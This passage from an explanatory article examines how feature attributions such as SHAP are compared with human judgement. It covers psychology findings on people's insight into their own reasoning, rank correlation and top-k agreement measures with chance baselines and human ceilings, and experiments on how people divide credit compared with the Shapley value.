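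Each of these correlations compares group averages for only five details, so the three low ones are imprecise and none of them measures one person's insight. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better. They add that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not rule out accurate reports in other conditions, for instance if people were told in advance to watch their own thinking.

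In policy-capturing studies, a person judges many cases, and researchers fit a statistical model that predicts the judgements from the features. They then compare the fitted weights with the weights the person states. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968), two stockbrokers rated 128 invented companies described by 11 factors, such as dividend yield and profit trend. One broker had picked the factors himself and could justify each at length, but only six had a statistically significant individual effect on his ratings.

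Each broker then divided 100 points among the factors according to how much they had affected his ratings. The first broker's points closely matched an index of how far each factor shifted his average rating, and the second broker's matched it less well. A different index, based on each factor's share of the variance, matched neither broker's points. Slovic took this as a reason to prefer the first index, because he thought experts should have some insight into their own weights. But the comparison was supposed to test that insight, so the first broker's close match is weak evidence for it.

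According to Nisbett and Wilson, a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies in every study that compared the weights people reported with the weights inferred from their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all of the studies found at least some correspondence. They attributed it to training, since clinical psychologists and stockbrokers learn explicit rules for weighing evidence. They proposed asking experts for their weights before they see any cases, or for the weights an average colleague would use, and crediting them with insight only if their reports of their own weights were more accurate than these. Without this control, a loan officer would probably appear to have insight because she can recite the lending policy.

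More recent work is more favourable to self-reports. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared people's stated weights with the weights that best fitted their choices, and found average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86 across its studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the method they had used to choose, two to three times the rate expected by chance. Decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their weights.

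Cash and Oppenheimer argue that the classic studies gave noisy estimates. Some required more than 100 judgements, which tires people and may push them towards simpler strategies. Simple regressions also assume that more of a good feature is always better, so they miss the preference of a buyer who wants a mid-sized house. Their own method needs about a dozen choices and allows for such preferences. People who knew their own weights better, as measured by this method, were also more satisfied with their choices.

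The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of influence. In the newer studies, people weighed attributes that the researchers had listed for them, as an officer does with an application form. Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied influences that few people would think to list, such as a product's place on a table. People's stated weights are therefore probably a reasonable guide to how they use listed features, but a poor guide to what else affects their judgements.

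Fitted weights are not a perfect standard either. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) say that such models of judgement are useful even when they do not mirror the judge's mental operations. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* points out that different indices of fitted importance often disagree when features are correlated. Correlation also makes the marginal and conditional rules for Shapley scores give different results.

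### Before or after seeing the attribution

An officer can list the features that matter in order before she sees the attribution, or she can look at the attribution and say whether it is reasonable. Approval rates will usually be higher than agreement with her own list, partly because approval is an easier test. Five features have 120 possible orders. If she would accept any order that puts neither postcode nor age in the first two places, she would accept 36 of them. A method that ordered the features at random would then get her approval 30% of the time but match her own list less than 1% of the time.

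Naming a plausible factor also encourages people to agree that it mattered. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film. When the experimenter apologised for it and asked whether it had influenced them, 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants may have sensed what the experimenter expected. An officer reviewing her own bank's official explanation could feel similar pressure to agree with it.

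People can also give reasons for a choice they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked for the reasons behind the choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% by any measure, including an interview afterwards. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. Participants explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

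Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* adds that many people still miss such changes in studies that take attention, engagement and social effects into account. But the participants believed they were defending their own choice, while the officer knows that the attribution came from software. She may therefore be more critical, and the faces experiment cannot show how much her approval would be inflated.

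Asking the officer whether the attribution swayed her would not help much. In an unpublished study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, 60 students estimated how people would typically behave in three experiments, and some of them first learned how one person had behaved. This information strongly affected some estimates and did not affect others, but the students reported relying on it moderately in every case.

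Approval can still be informative, because an attribution may remind the officer of a feature she had overlooked. Researchers would do better to record each officer's own list of important features first, then show some officers the real attribution and others an attribution for a different applicant. If the two groups approve about equally often, we learn little about the real attribution from their approval.

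### How many people to ask

Experts may rank features very differently. Slovic's first broker recruited the second because he thought they approached stocks in a similar way, yet their ratings of the 128 companies correlated only .32. The first relied more on price and volume charts, and the second on company accounts. An average of their rankings would describe neither broker, and adding more brokers of both kinds would not fix this. Researchers who find such groups should report a separate ranking for each.

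If people differ without forming such groups, a larger panel gives a more stable average. *The complementary role of affect-based and cognitive heuristics* reports the weights, out of 100, that people gave to four product attributes. The averages were 30.7, 24.7, 22.3 and 22.2, with standard deviations between 10.5 and 13.5, so the weights varied more between people than the averages did between attributes.

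If these figures describe the whole population, and each person's weights for different attributes vary independently, a panel of five would put the top two attributes in the wrong order more than one time in five. A panel of 20 would do so about one time in 16, and a panel of 50 less than one time in 100. The real risk is somewhat higher, because giving more points to one attribute leaves fewer for the others. The bottom two attributes differ by only 0.1 points, so no practical panel could reliably order them, and it makes sense to treat them as tied.

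Highlighting raises the same problem. Suppose 40% of people would mark a word, and researchers keep only words that a majority of a panel marks. A panel of three would wrongly keep the word about 35% of the time, and a panel of 15 about 21% of the time.

Averaging answers across a larger panel also makes individuals look more accurate than they are because, as Cash and Oppenheimer point out, people's errors tend to cancel out. This matters if a single officer will review each loan. Asking the same people twice, as Cash and Oppenheimer did 24 to 48 hours apart, also helps researchers avoid mistaking day-to-day variation in one person's answers for disagreement between experts.

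## Scoring the agreement between two rankings

Suppose the bank asks a second loan officer, who has not seen the scoring formula, to rank the features by how much they matter for the woman it refused. His order is repayment history, income, debt, age, postcode. The order from her Shapley values is income, debt, postcode, repayment history, age. Researchers compare two such lists by computing a single number, and the common measures can suggest very different levels of agreement for the same pair.

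### Spearman and Kendall

Spearman's correlation uses the gap between a feature's positions on the two lists:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In the formula, d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. Identical lists score 1, reversed lists score −1, and random orders average 0. On the two loan lists, income, debt and age each differ by one place, postcode by two and repayment history by three. The squared differences add up to 16, so the score is 1 − 96/120 = 0.2.

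Kendall's correlation is the number of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five features make ten pairs. The lists agree on six and disagree on four, so the score is also 0.2. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) relates Kendall's correlation to the number of swaps of neighbouring features needed to turn one list into the other, which is four here.

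The two measures differ most when a single feature is far out of place. If two lists of five features match except that one puts the other's last feature first, Kendall's score is 0.2 but Spearman's is 0, because Spearman squares the gap of four places. Kendall's score is easier to interpret. A score of 0.2 means that the lists agree on the order of 60% of pairs, while random orders would agree on 50% on average.

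Both measures fit best when someone has ranked every feature and the list is short enough for each position to reflect a real judgement.

### When the top of the list matters most

A model with 100 features may have a few large Shapley scores and a long tail of scores near zero, whose order is mostly noise. If two rankings agreed exactly on the top five features and ordered the other 95 at random, their Spearman correlation would average only 0.14 and their Kendall correlation only 0.10.

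Vigna found this pattern when he ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by several measures of prominence. The rankings by number of incoming links and by PageRank, Google's original measure, had very similar top 20s, but their Kendall correlation was 0.75. Among pages with only one or two incoming links, it was 0.31. Conversely, the ranking by closeness put obscure pages at the top but had a correlation of 0.92 with a more sensible ranking, because the two agreed almost exactly on 89% of the pages.

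One solution is to use a correlation that gives the top positions more weight, and *Weighting by Tying* (2023) reviews several. One of them, which Vigna attributes to Iman and Conover, replaces each position with a "Savage score" and then computes the Pearson correlation between the scores. The feature in position i of n gets 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n, so five features get 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20. If two lists of five features are identical, swapping the first two features on one list lowers this correlation to 0.63, while swapping the last two lowers it to 0.98. Spearman's correlation is 0.9 in both cases.

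Another solution is to compare only the top k features. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Almost all thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, so the paper's measures use only positions and signs. "Feature agreement" is the share of the top k features that two lists have in common. "Rank agreement" counts only the shared features that hold the same position on both lists.

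The second officer's top three and the woman's Shapley top three share income and debt, so feature agreement is two out of three. This is almost no evidence that the rankings agree, because two random top threes drawn from five features share 60% of their features on average, and 70% of the time they share at least two. Rank agreement is zero, because income and debt are each one place lower on the officer's list.

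### The same officer against another ranking

The model's global Shapley values rank the features in the order repayment history, income, debt, postcode, age. The officer's list is the same except that the last two are swapped.

| Measure | Officer and applicant's Shapley order | Officer and global Shapley order | Average for random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Kendall | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
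| Correlation of Savage scores | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Top-three feature agreement | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| Top-three rank agreement | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The officer, the model and the attribution method are the same in both columns. The bank asked the officer about one woman, but he probably answered about lending in general. A researcher who compared his list with the local ranking for that woman would report that SHAP disagrees with experts, while one who compared it with the global ranking would report close agreement. An agreement score therefore means little unless the researcher reports which ranking people were asked for and which ranking the method produced.

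### Ties and signs

Suppose the officer declines to rank age and postcode because he thinks neither should matter. If the software breaks the tie by putting age first, both Spearman and Kendall are 0.2 for this applicant. If it puts postcode first, both are 0.4. An arbitrary tie-breaking rule could therefore double the score.

Vigna describes the version of Kendall's correlation for ties, which avoids this. A tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, and the divisor becomes the square root of the product of the two lists' untied pair counts. The officer's list now has nine untied pairs, and the other list has ten. The lists agree on six pairs and disagree on three, so the score is 3/√(10 × 9), or about 0.32. For Spearman's correlation, tied features share the average of their positions, which gives 0.31. Researchers can also treat Shapley scores as tied if they differ by less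 than their estimation error.

None of the scores so far account for the direction of a feature's effect, but 19 of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed counted a mismatch in direction as a disagreement. One had seen a bankruptcy contribute to a loan denial in one explanation and count against the denial in another.

To include signs, a researcher can order the features from the most favourable to the most damaging. Suppose the officer says that the woman's repayment history helps her and everything else hurts her. His signed order is history, postcode, age, debt, income, and the Shapley order is history, age, postcode, debt, income. Spearman's correlation is 0.9. If he had thought that her history hurt her, the correlation would be -0.1, but the unsigned score is 0.2 in both cases.

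The signed score can also overstate agreement. Someone who knew only that the woman's history was in her favour, and guessed the rest, would score 0.5 on average. The signed order also doesn't show that the officer thinks her history matters most while its Shapley value is small.

When features are ranked by signed score, those with scores near zero fall in the middle, so a weighted measure should emphasise both ends of the list. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) used a weighted signed correlation for this reason in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*.

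### Highlighted text

When a person highlights the important words in a text, the highlighted words all tie with each other, and so do the rest. Kendall's correlation therefore cannot reach 1 if the attribution gives every word a different score. If a person highlights 4 words out of 20 and the attribution gives those four its highest scores, tau-b, the version of Kendall's correlation that adjusts for ties, is only 0.58.

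Token F1 fits highlighting better. It treats the attribution's top k words as highlights and combines precision, the share of those words that the person marked, with recall, the share of the person's marked words that are in the top k. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. If the attribution's top five words include three of the four that the person marked, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

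Token F1 depends on k, the number of top-ranked words taken from the attribution. A simple choice is to set k to the number of words the person marked, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. Token F1 suits systems that show readers a fixed set of highlighted words.

The area under the precision-recall curve does not require choosing k. The curve plots precision against recall at each position in the attribution's ranking. A common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at each marked word. If the person's four words are in positions 1, 2, 5 and 10, the precisions are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and the area is 0.75. This measure suits attributions that score every word. Neither measure reflects which of the marked words the person thought most important.

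### A random attribution as the floor

Random orders average 0 on Spearman and Kendall, but not on the other measures. In the example with 20 words, they would average 0.22 on F1 and 0.31 on the area under the curve. If the text had 200 words and the person still marked four, these averages would fall to about 0.02 and 0.04. A score of 0.3 could therefore be good on a long text but no better than chance on a short one.

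The usual correction is (s − π) / (1 − π), where s is the score and π is its average under chance. The corrected score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. The officer's top-three overlap of 67% becomes 0.17. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, apply this correction to models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA, where the score is how much of a protein's known binding pattern an attribution recovers. Across 268 proteins, differences in pattern length alone made the chance level vary 3.6-fold.

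Of the five proteins examined closely in the preprint, one that an earlier study had treated as a partial failure had the second-highest corrected score. It also ranked second on the uncorrected scores from the preprint's own models, so the correction alone does not explain the difference from the earlier result. The correction matters more for the loan model, where the chance level is 60%, than for these proteins, where it is a few percent.

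Random rankings score higher on some measures than on others, which can also make one measure look more favourable than another. Krishna and colleagues compared attribution methods on a model that assessed criminal defendants using seven features, and found slightly higher scores for top-five feature agreement and agreement on pairs than for their other measures. With seven features, random rankings would average 71% on top-five feature agreement and 50% on pairs, but 0 on rank correlation.

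A uniformly random order may be too low a floor. Han and Kim point out that binding patterns tend to sit near the middle of the stretch of DNA a model reads, so knowing this alone beats uniform chance by a factor of 1.6 to 2. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) makes a similar point about heart scans. When a random map goes through the same software as a real attribution, its overlap with the heart chamber differs from the chamber's share of the image, because both kinds of model tested produce maps with their own structure. The paper recommends measuring the chance level instead of calculating it from areas.

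For the loan model, a stricter baseline is the Shapley ranking for a different applicant. If the officer's list matches that ranking as well as it matches the woman's, his agreement with hers is not specific to her case.

### Agreement between people as the ceiling

People disagree with each other, so no attribution can match all of them perfectly. Suppose a third officer answers the same question with debt, income, repayment history, postcode, age. His Spearman correlation with the second officer is 0.5. The woman's Shapley order scores 0.2 with the second officer and 0.8 with the third, an average of 0.5, so by this measure the attribution agrees with the two officers as well as they agree with each other. Two officers are far too few to establish a ceiling, but an average of 0.5 looks much better against the officers' own correlation of 0.5 than against a perfect score of 1.

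For larger panels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) gives it as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. This is the chance correction above, written in terms of disagreement.

The ceiling and the score should come from the same kind of comparison. An attribution can agree with a panel's average ranking more closely than individual members agree with each other, because averaging cancels out some individual errors. It is fairer to compare each person with the average of the others, and the attribution with those same averages.

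*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) shows why a ceiling is useful. An NLP researcher and the language model GPT-4 each ranked the words in film reviews and in short requests to a voice assistant by importance. Four versions of Shapley attribution, applied to a BERT language model, had average Spearman correlations of only 0.10 to 0.23 with the researcher's rankings. GPT-4's rankings had correlations of 0.71 and 0.86 with the researcher's on the two datasets, so a much higher score was possible. Without this ceiling, the attributions' low scores might have reflected disagreement between people about which words matter. The ceiling is an imperfect stand-in for agreement between people, because one judge was a language model and the other was a single researcher.

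Lu also reports that the most influential words for Shapley and for the researcher overlapped by 45% to 65% at the smaller cut-offs. The overlap expected by chance equals the cut-off, so an overlap of 50% is well above chance for the top fifth of the words but equal to chance for the top half.

Variation between SHAP runs also limits how well SHAP can agree with people. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on the same credit model and the same refused applicant, and the two runs' top three features did not overlap. A person whose top three matched one run's would have shared none with the other. Researchers should therefore rerun SHAP and score the runs against each other before comparing it with people.

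### Averaging over cases

One applicant is too few to judge a method. With five features, a random order has a Spearman correlation of 0.2 or more 39% of the time, and 0.9 or more 4% of the time. Over 100 applicants, the average correlation for independent random orders would fall between -0.1 and 0.1 about 95% of the time. An average of 0.2 would therefore be clearly above chance, but still weak.

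An average can hide how the scores are spread. Han and Kim found that the scores for individual DNA sequences were mostly near 0 or near 1, so they recommend reporting the share of sequences above 0.5 next to the mean. Hwang and colleagues similarly calculate how often the difference between two runs exceeds a reference level derived from randomly perturbed rankings.

The result also depends on whether researchers average before or after scoring. If they average the rankings over all applicants and then correlate the averages, they are comparing global rankings, and a loan officer who gives the same list for every applicant can score well. If they score each applicant separately and then average the scores, that officer will do badly on applicants whose Shapley order is unusual. Researchers need the average of the separate scores to judge whether attributions will make sense to people reviewing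 individual loans.

### The criticism of rank correlation

Many language models have attention weights, numbers that control how much each word draws on the others. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that these weights do not explain a model's output, partly because they correlated weakly with the scores from attribution methods. Other researchers then used higher correlations with such scores as evidence that their versions of attention were more faithful.

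Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested this practice with five attribution methods, two kinds of language model and five datasets. On one of the models, DistilBERT, hardly any of the methods agreed with each other. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP, but their average Kendall correlation was between 0.04 and 0.18 on DistilBERT, depending on the dataset, and between 0.22 and 0.81 on an older kind of model. If established methods don't agree with each other, it is hard to see why a new one should have to agree with them.

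They also show that explanations can look alike and still have uncorrelated rankings. For one film review, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average Kendall correlation between their rankings was 0.01. They doubt that there is one ideal ranking to recover. For example, if two words together make a contradiction, it is unclear which matters more. They conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations, and should check whether explanations match human intuition for the task.

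A common suggestion, also made by Jain and Wallace, is to compare only the top k words, on the grounds that full rankings are not expected to match and that this removes most of the noise. Neely and colleagues object that there is no systematic way to choose k across models and datasets, and that top-k measures give mixed results. Krishna and colleagues, for example, found widespread disagreement whichever k they used.

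*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) estimates k separately for each sentence. Its agreement measure leaves out words that no method selected, because counting agreement on unimportant words would inflate the score.

The reply works for the film-review example, where the noise came from the order of minor words. It does not help where methods disagree about the most important words or where several rankings are equally reasonable. The problem in those cases is the single reference ranking, which a better distance measure would not fix. Researchers can instead compare an attribution with each of several people's rankings and see whether it falls within the range of those rankings.

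The criticism applies only partly to comparisons with people. Neely and colleagues object to treating similarity between methods as evidence of faithfulness. They add that, without a known correct explanation, rank correlation measures only whether two rankings are similar. Similarity is the right thing to measure for a researcher who wants to know how closely SHAP matches loan officers. Neely and colleagues suggest checking explanations against human intuition instead, but this measures plausibility, so it cannot establish faithfulness either.

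## Whether people divide credit as the Shapley value does

Researchers can test whether people who understand a model divide credit as the Shapley value does by describing a small model completely, asking people to divide one of its outputs among the inputs, and comparing their answers with the Shapley values. The developers of SHAP did this with three small models. Experimenters in economics and computer science have studied a similar question about how people divide money and rewards.

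### Three small models

Lundberg and Lee recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In one study, 30 participants assigned credit to fever and cough for the sickness score of a patient with both symptoms. The score is 2 when a patient has both symptoms, 5 when she has only one, and 0 when she has neither.

Adding either symptom first raises the score from 0 to 5, and adding the other then lowers it to 2. Each symptom therefore contributes +5 in one order and -3 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. A participant who only imagined curing one symptom would get a different answer, since curing either one raises the score by 3, which suggests that each contributes -3.

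In the other 2017 study, 52 people read a story about three men who together won money based on the highest score among them on a set of questions. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they won $5. The top scorer adds $5 if he joins before the runner-up and $1 if he joins after him, an average of $3. The runner-up adds $4 if he joins before the top scorer and nothing if he joins after him, an average of $2. The third man never adds anything.

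The 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues used Model A, the tree from the earlier fever and cough example, which outputs 80 when both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. The researchers showed the tree to 34 people and told them it gave the risk of a disease. One person's risk had risen from the average of 20 to 80 because they had both symptoms, and participants divided the 60-point rise between the two symptoms. The Shapley value gives each symptom 30, while the Saabas method gives fever 20 and cough 40.

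Lundberg and Lee reported that SHAP matched people's judgements much more closely than LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that compares an input with a reference input. In the 2018 study, the most popular answer was to divide credit equally between fever and cough. Fewer people gave more credit to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. Weerts and colleagues later cited both papers as showing that, of several explanation techniques, SHAP matches people's judgements best.

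### Other rules that fit the answers

That summary is broader than the evidence, because simpler rules predict the same answers:

| Output to divide | Shapley value | Equal split | In proportion to what each adds alone | What each adds when joining last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness score of 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | -3, -3 |
| Winnings of $5 | 3, 2, 0 | 1.67 each | 2.78, 2.22, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rise in risk of 60 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 40, 40 |

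The 2018 study is good evidence that most people do not find the Saabas division natural. It does not show whether participants averaged over the orders in which the symptoms could be added or simply saw two symptoms and halved the number. The two symptoms are interchangeable in both medical examples, so any rule that treats them alike and shares out the whole total gives the Shapley answer. Model B, in which cough matters more, could have separated the two groups. The Shapley value for Model B gives cough 35 and fever 30, while an equal split gives each 32.5, so participants would need to answer to within a few points.

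The winnings story is a better test, because it distinguishes the Shapley value from an equal split and from giving everything to the top scorer. However, a participant who divided the $5 in proportion to the men's scores and rounded to whole dollars would also answer $3, $2 and $0, without considering any order of joining. Scores of 9, 3 and 3 would distinguish these two rules, because the Shapley value would divide the $9 into $7, $1 and $1, and the proportional rule would divide it into $5.40, $1.80 and $1.80.

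Both 2017 studies report only the most common answer. With 30 participants, an answer given by only five people could be the most common if the other 25 were spread over enough alternatives. The 2018 paper is more informative because it reports how all 34 people answered. The second most popular choice, giving more credit to fever, matched neither SHAP nor Saabas. Fever is at the top of the tree, so the drawing may have influenced some people.

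The wording of the stories also settled choices that an analyst usually has to make, such as the baseline. Describing the sickness score as 0 without symptoms suggests a baseline of 0, which gives each symptom a Shapley value of 1. If the baseline is instead the average score over all four combinations of symptoms, each equally common, it is 3. Knowing that one symptom is present raises the average to 3.5, and knowing that both are present lowers it to 2, so each symptom's Shapley value is -0.5. A participant who answers 1 and 1 agrees with the first calculation but disagrees with the second even about the direction of the effect.

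None of the three examples had correlated features, so the studies cannot show whether people's intuitions favour the marginal or the conditional rule for absent features.

### Dividing money among musicians

Experimenters have also used more varied games to test the Shapley value on its original task, dividing money. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked people to divide earnings among three others. The people dividing the money earned the same whatever they chose, so they had no financial reason to favour one split.

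In one version of the experiment, the recipients answered trivia questions to earn objects such as shoes and bicycle parts, which had value only when combined with other recipients' objects. In another, they got the same objects at random. In a third, participants read about three hypothetical musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio but not alone. Each participant saw seven games, which differed in how much each pair and the whole group could earn.

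In one game, the trio earns $900. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 could earn $600, and 2 and 3 could earn $400. Musician 1 adds nothing when she joins first, $800 or $600 when she joins second, and $500 when she joins last, so her Shapley value is $400. The Shapley values of musicians 2 and 3 are $300 and $200. On average, participants gave the three musicians about $374, $296 and $231, a division between the Shapley value and an equal split.

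This pattern held across the games. The average division was close to

equal share + δ × (Shapley value − equal share)

where δ is 0 for an equal split and 1 for the Shapley value. The best-fitting δ was about 0.37 in both versions with objects, whether or not the recipients had earned them, and 0.61 in the version with musicians. The formula accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the average divisions.

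The Shapley value is the only division that shares out the whole total and meets three other conditions. Symmetry requires equal shares for players who contribute equally to every group. Additivity requires that a player's share in two games added together equals the sum of their shares in each. The dummy condition requires that a player who never adds anything gets nothing.

The average divisions satisfied symmetry and, with a few exceptions, additivity, but they clearly broke the dummy condition. When two musicians could earn $600 without the third, who added nothing, participants gave the third an average of $95. Depending on the version, only 27% to 35% of participants gave such a player nothing.

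De Clippel and Rozen prove that, in games like theirs, any division that shares out everything and satisfies symmetry and additivity must be a mixture of the kind in the formula. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) describes the same mixture using a weaker dummy condition, under which a player who adds nothing gets a fixed fraction of the average share. These averages may therefore differ from the Shapley value only because people are generous to players who add nothing.

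Averages can hide differences between people. When de Clippel and Rozen allowed each person a δ of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, the pure Shapley value best described only 5% of people in the trivia version, 11% when the objects were random and 20% with the musicians. An equal split best described 38%, 51% and 20%, respectively. The researchers had excluded 12 people who divided the money unequally among three interchangeable players, which removed some of the people most likely to break symmetry.

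If every contribution is positive and δ is above 0, the mixture keeps the players in the same order, because it moves each share the same fraction of the way towards the average. A person who followed the formula with a δ of 0.37 would therefore rank the players as the Shapley value does.

### When players can earn something alone

A single feature usually changes a model's expected output even when no other feature is known, but in de Clippel and Rozen's games nobody could earn anything alone. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, d'Eon and Larson (2020) removed this restriction. They showed Mechanical Turk workers what each of three video game characters, each pair and the whole group could earn, then asked them to divide 60 pieces of gold among the characters. After discarding careless responses, they had 75 participants in one experiment and 74 in another.

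The most common answer in the experiment with 75 people was an equal split, and at least 25 people chose it in each game. In one purely additive game, the players earned 30, 20 and 10 alone, and every group earned the sum of its members' amounts. The loan model is also additive, so even there a substantial minority of people might give the features equal scores.

People who divided the gold unequally paid close attention to what each player could earn alone. In one game, player A could earn 40 alone and the others 10 each, while any pair or the whole group could earn 60. The Shapley values are 30, 15 and 15, but 14 people gave answers close to 40, 10 and 10. In another game with the same Shapley values, where A could earn 15 alone and the others nothing, only three people gave such answers.

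The researchers then designed games in which solo earnings pointed away from the Shapley value. In one of them, the earnings were:

| Players | Gold |
|---|---|
| A alone | 10 |
| B alone | 10 |
| C alone | 0 |
| A and B | 30 |
| A and C | 40 |
| B and C | 10 |
| All three | 60 |

The Shapley values are 30 for A and 15 each for B and C, because A and C earn much more together than B and C do. Alone, though, A and B look equally valuable and C looks worthless. In the six games of this type, most answers fell between an equal split and one giving 30 each to A and B and nothing to C. In four of them, nobody chose the Shapley values.

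Here the difference does change the ranking, because most people tended to put A and B equal first, while the Shapley value puts A first and ties B with C. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, using tied ranks, is 0.5.

d'Eon and Larson also tried to describe each person's choices with a broader family of rules, which includes the mixtures of the Shapley value and an equal split and can treat single players and pairs differently. Even when they allowed the predicted division to miss by a total of 10 gold pieces in any game, these rules described only about 40% of participants, and most of those had split equally every time.

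Attention to solo earnings could also explain the results of the 2017 winnings study. Each man's score was also what he could have won alone, so people who relied on solo earnings would have given answers close to 3, 2 and 0, matching the Shapley value by coincidence.

### The conditions people kept and broke

| Condition | de Clippel and Rozen | d'Eon and Larson |
|---|---|---|
| The shares add up to the total | Required by the task | Required by the task |
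| Equal contributors get equal shares | Kept on average | Kept in 87% of divisions |
| Shares add across games | Mostly kept on average | Broken |
| A player who adds nothing gets nothing | Broken | Broken in 89% of divisions |

The two results on additivity are compatible. d'Eon and Larson tested additivity by raising all three players' solo earnings by the same amount and changing nothing else. An additive and symmetric rule must then give the same division as before. People gave the same division in only 58% of these comparisons, and most of the matches came from people who always split equally. de Clippel and Rozen could not have run this test, because every player's solo earnings were zero in their experiment.

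Participants did follow some weaker rules. One is that a player who contributes at least as much as another to every group should not get less, which held in 89% of divisions in d'Eon and Larson's first experiment and 96% in their second. When one feature dominates another in this way, people will probably rank the two in the same order as the Shapley value, or tie them. People are more likely to disagree with the Shapley value when one feature matters more alone and the other matters more in combination.

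People who give credit to a player who adds nothing break the dummy condition. If they also treat interchangeable players alike, they break consistency, the condition that Lundberg and Lee used to justify SHAP over rival methods. Consistency implies that a player who makes the same contributions in two games gets the same score in both. In a game where no group earns anything, all players are interchangeable and share a total of zero, so each gets zero. A player who adds nothing in another game makes the same zero contributions, so consistency requires that player to get zero there too.

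People might still accept consistency for feature attributions. Someone might pay a musician who added nothing because she turned up and played, but there is no similar reason to give credit to a postcode the model doesn't use. Context affected the answers even when people divided credit among players. The weight on the Shapley value was higher for musicians than for abstract objects, and one of d'Eon and Larson's participants explained that people who play such video games usually share their loot evenly. The close agreement Lundberg and Lee reported for the winnings story also suggests that the most common answer gave the third man little or nothing.

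Nobody in these money experiments divided credit among features, so the question needs a direct test. The earlier example of two identical features, only one of which the model uses, would be a natural test. The conditional rule splits the credit equally there, unlike the marginal rule. But some people split everything equally, and a researcher could mistake their habit for support for the conditional rule. The researcher could also ask the same people about a version in which the two features are independent. The conditional rule then gives all the credit to the feature the model uses, while people who habitually split equally would still give each feature half.

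## Comparisons with expert judgement on tabular predictions

For models trained on real records, researchers ask experts, such as doctors, which features matter and compare their judgements with the SHAP ranking. In the toy models and money games, participants knew everything that determined the total they were dividing.

### Students' intuitions about school grades

Weerts and colleagues studied people who decide whether a model's alerts, such as a flag on a suspicious payment, are correct. They expected SHAP to help these reviewers most when its explanations seemed reasonable, so they ran a pretest to measure how closely the explanations matched people's intuitions.

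Their model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It used 13 features, such as absences and previous failures, to predict whether pupils at two Portuguese schools would reach the pass mark in mathematics. Twenty students of computer science or industrial engineering took part in the pretest, in two groups that each judged ten pupils. They marked whether and how far each feature value made the outcome more or less likely, assessing the pupils rather than the model. The researchers compared these answers with the SHAP values.

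The average weighted correlation varied between pupils but was rarely much below 0. For most pupils it was above 0.20, which Weerts and colleagues describe as strong agreement.

A correlation of 0.20 is a low bar. For Spearman's correlation, it typically means that two lists order about 57% of feature pairs the same way, not far above chance. With 13 features, a single random order would exceed 0.20 about a quarter of the time, whether or not the measure gives extra weight to some positions. Averaging over about ten students makes a chance result less likely, but only if their answers are independent. Students probably share beliefs about why pupils fail, so a ranking that happens to match one student's answer will tend to match the others. Since the agreement exceeded 0.20 for most of the 20 pupils, it is probably real, but it could still be weak.

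*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* uses stricter language. It compares SHAP's ranking of 18 clinical features with a language model's and calls correlations of 0.32 to 0.47 "modest". One correlation, of 0.37, was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

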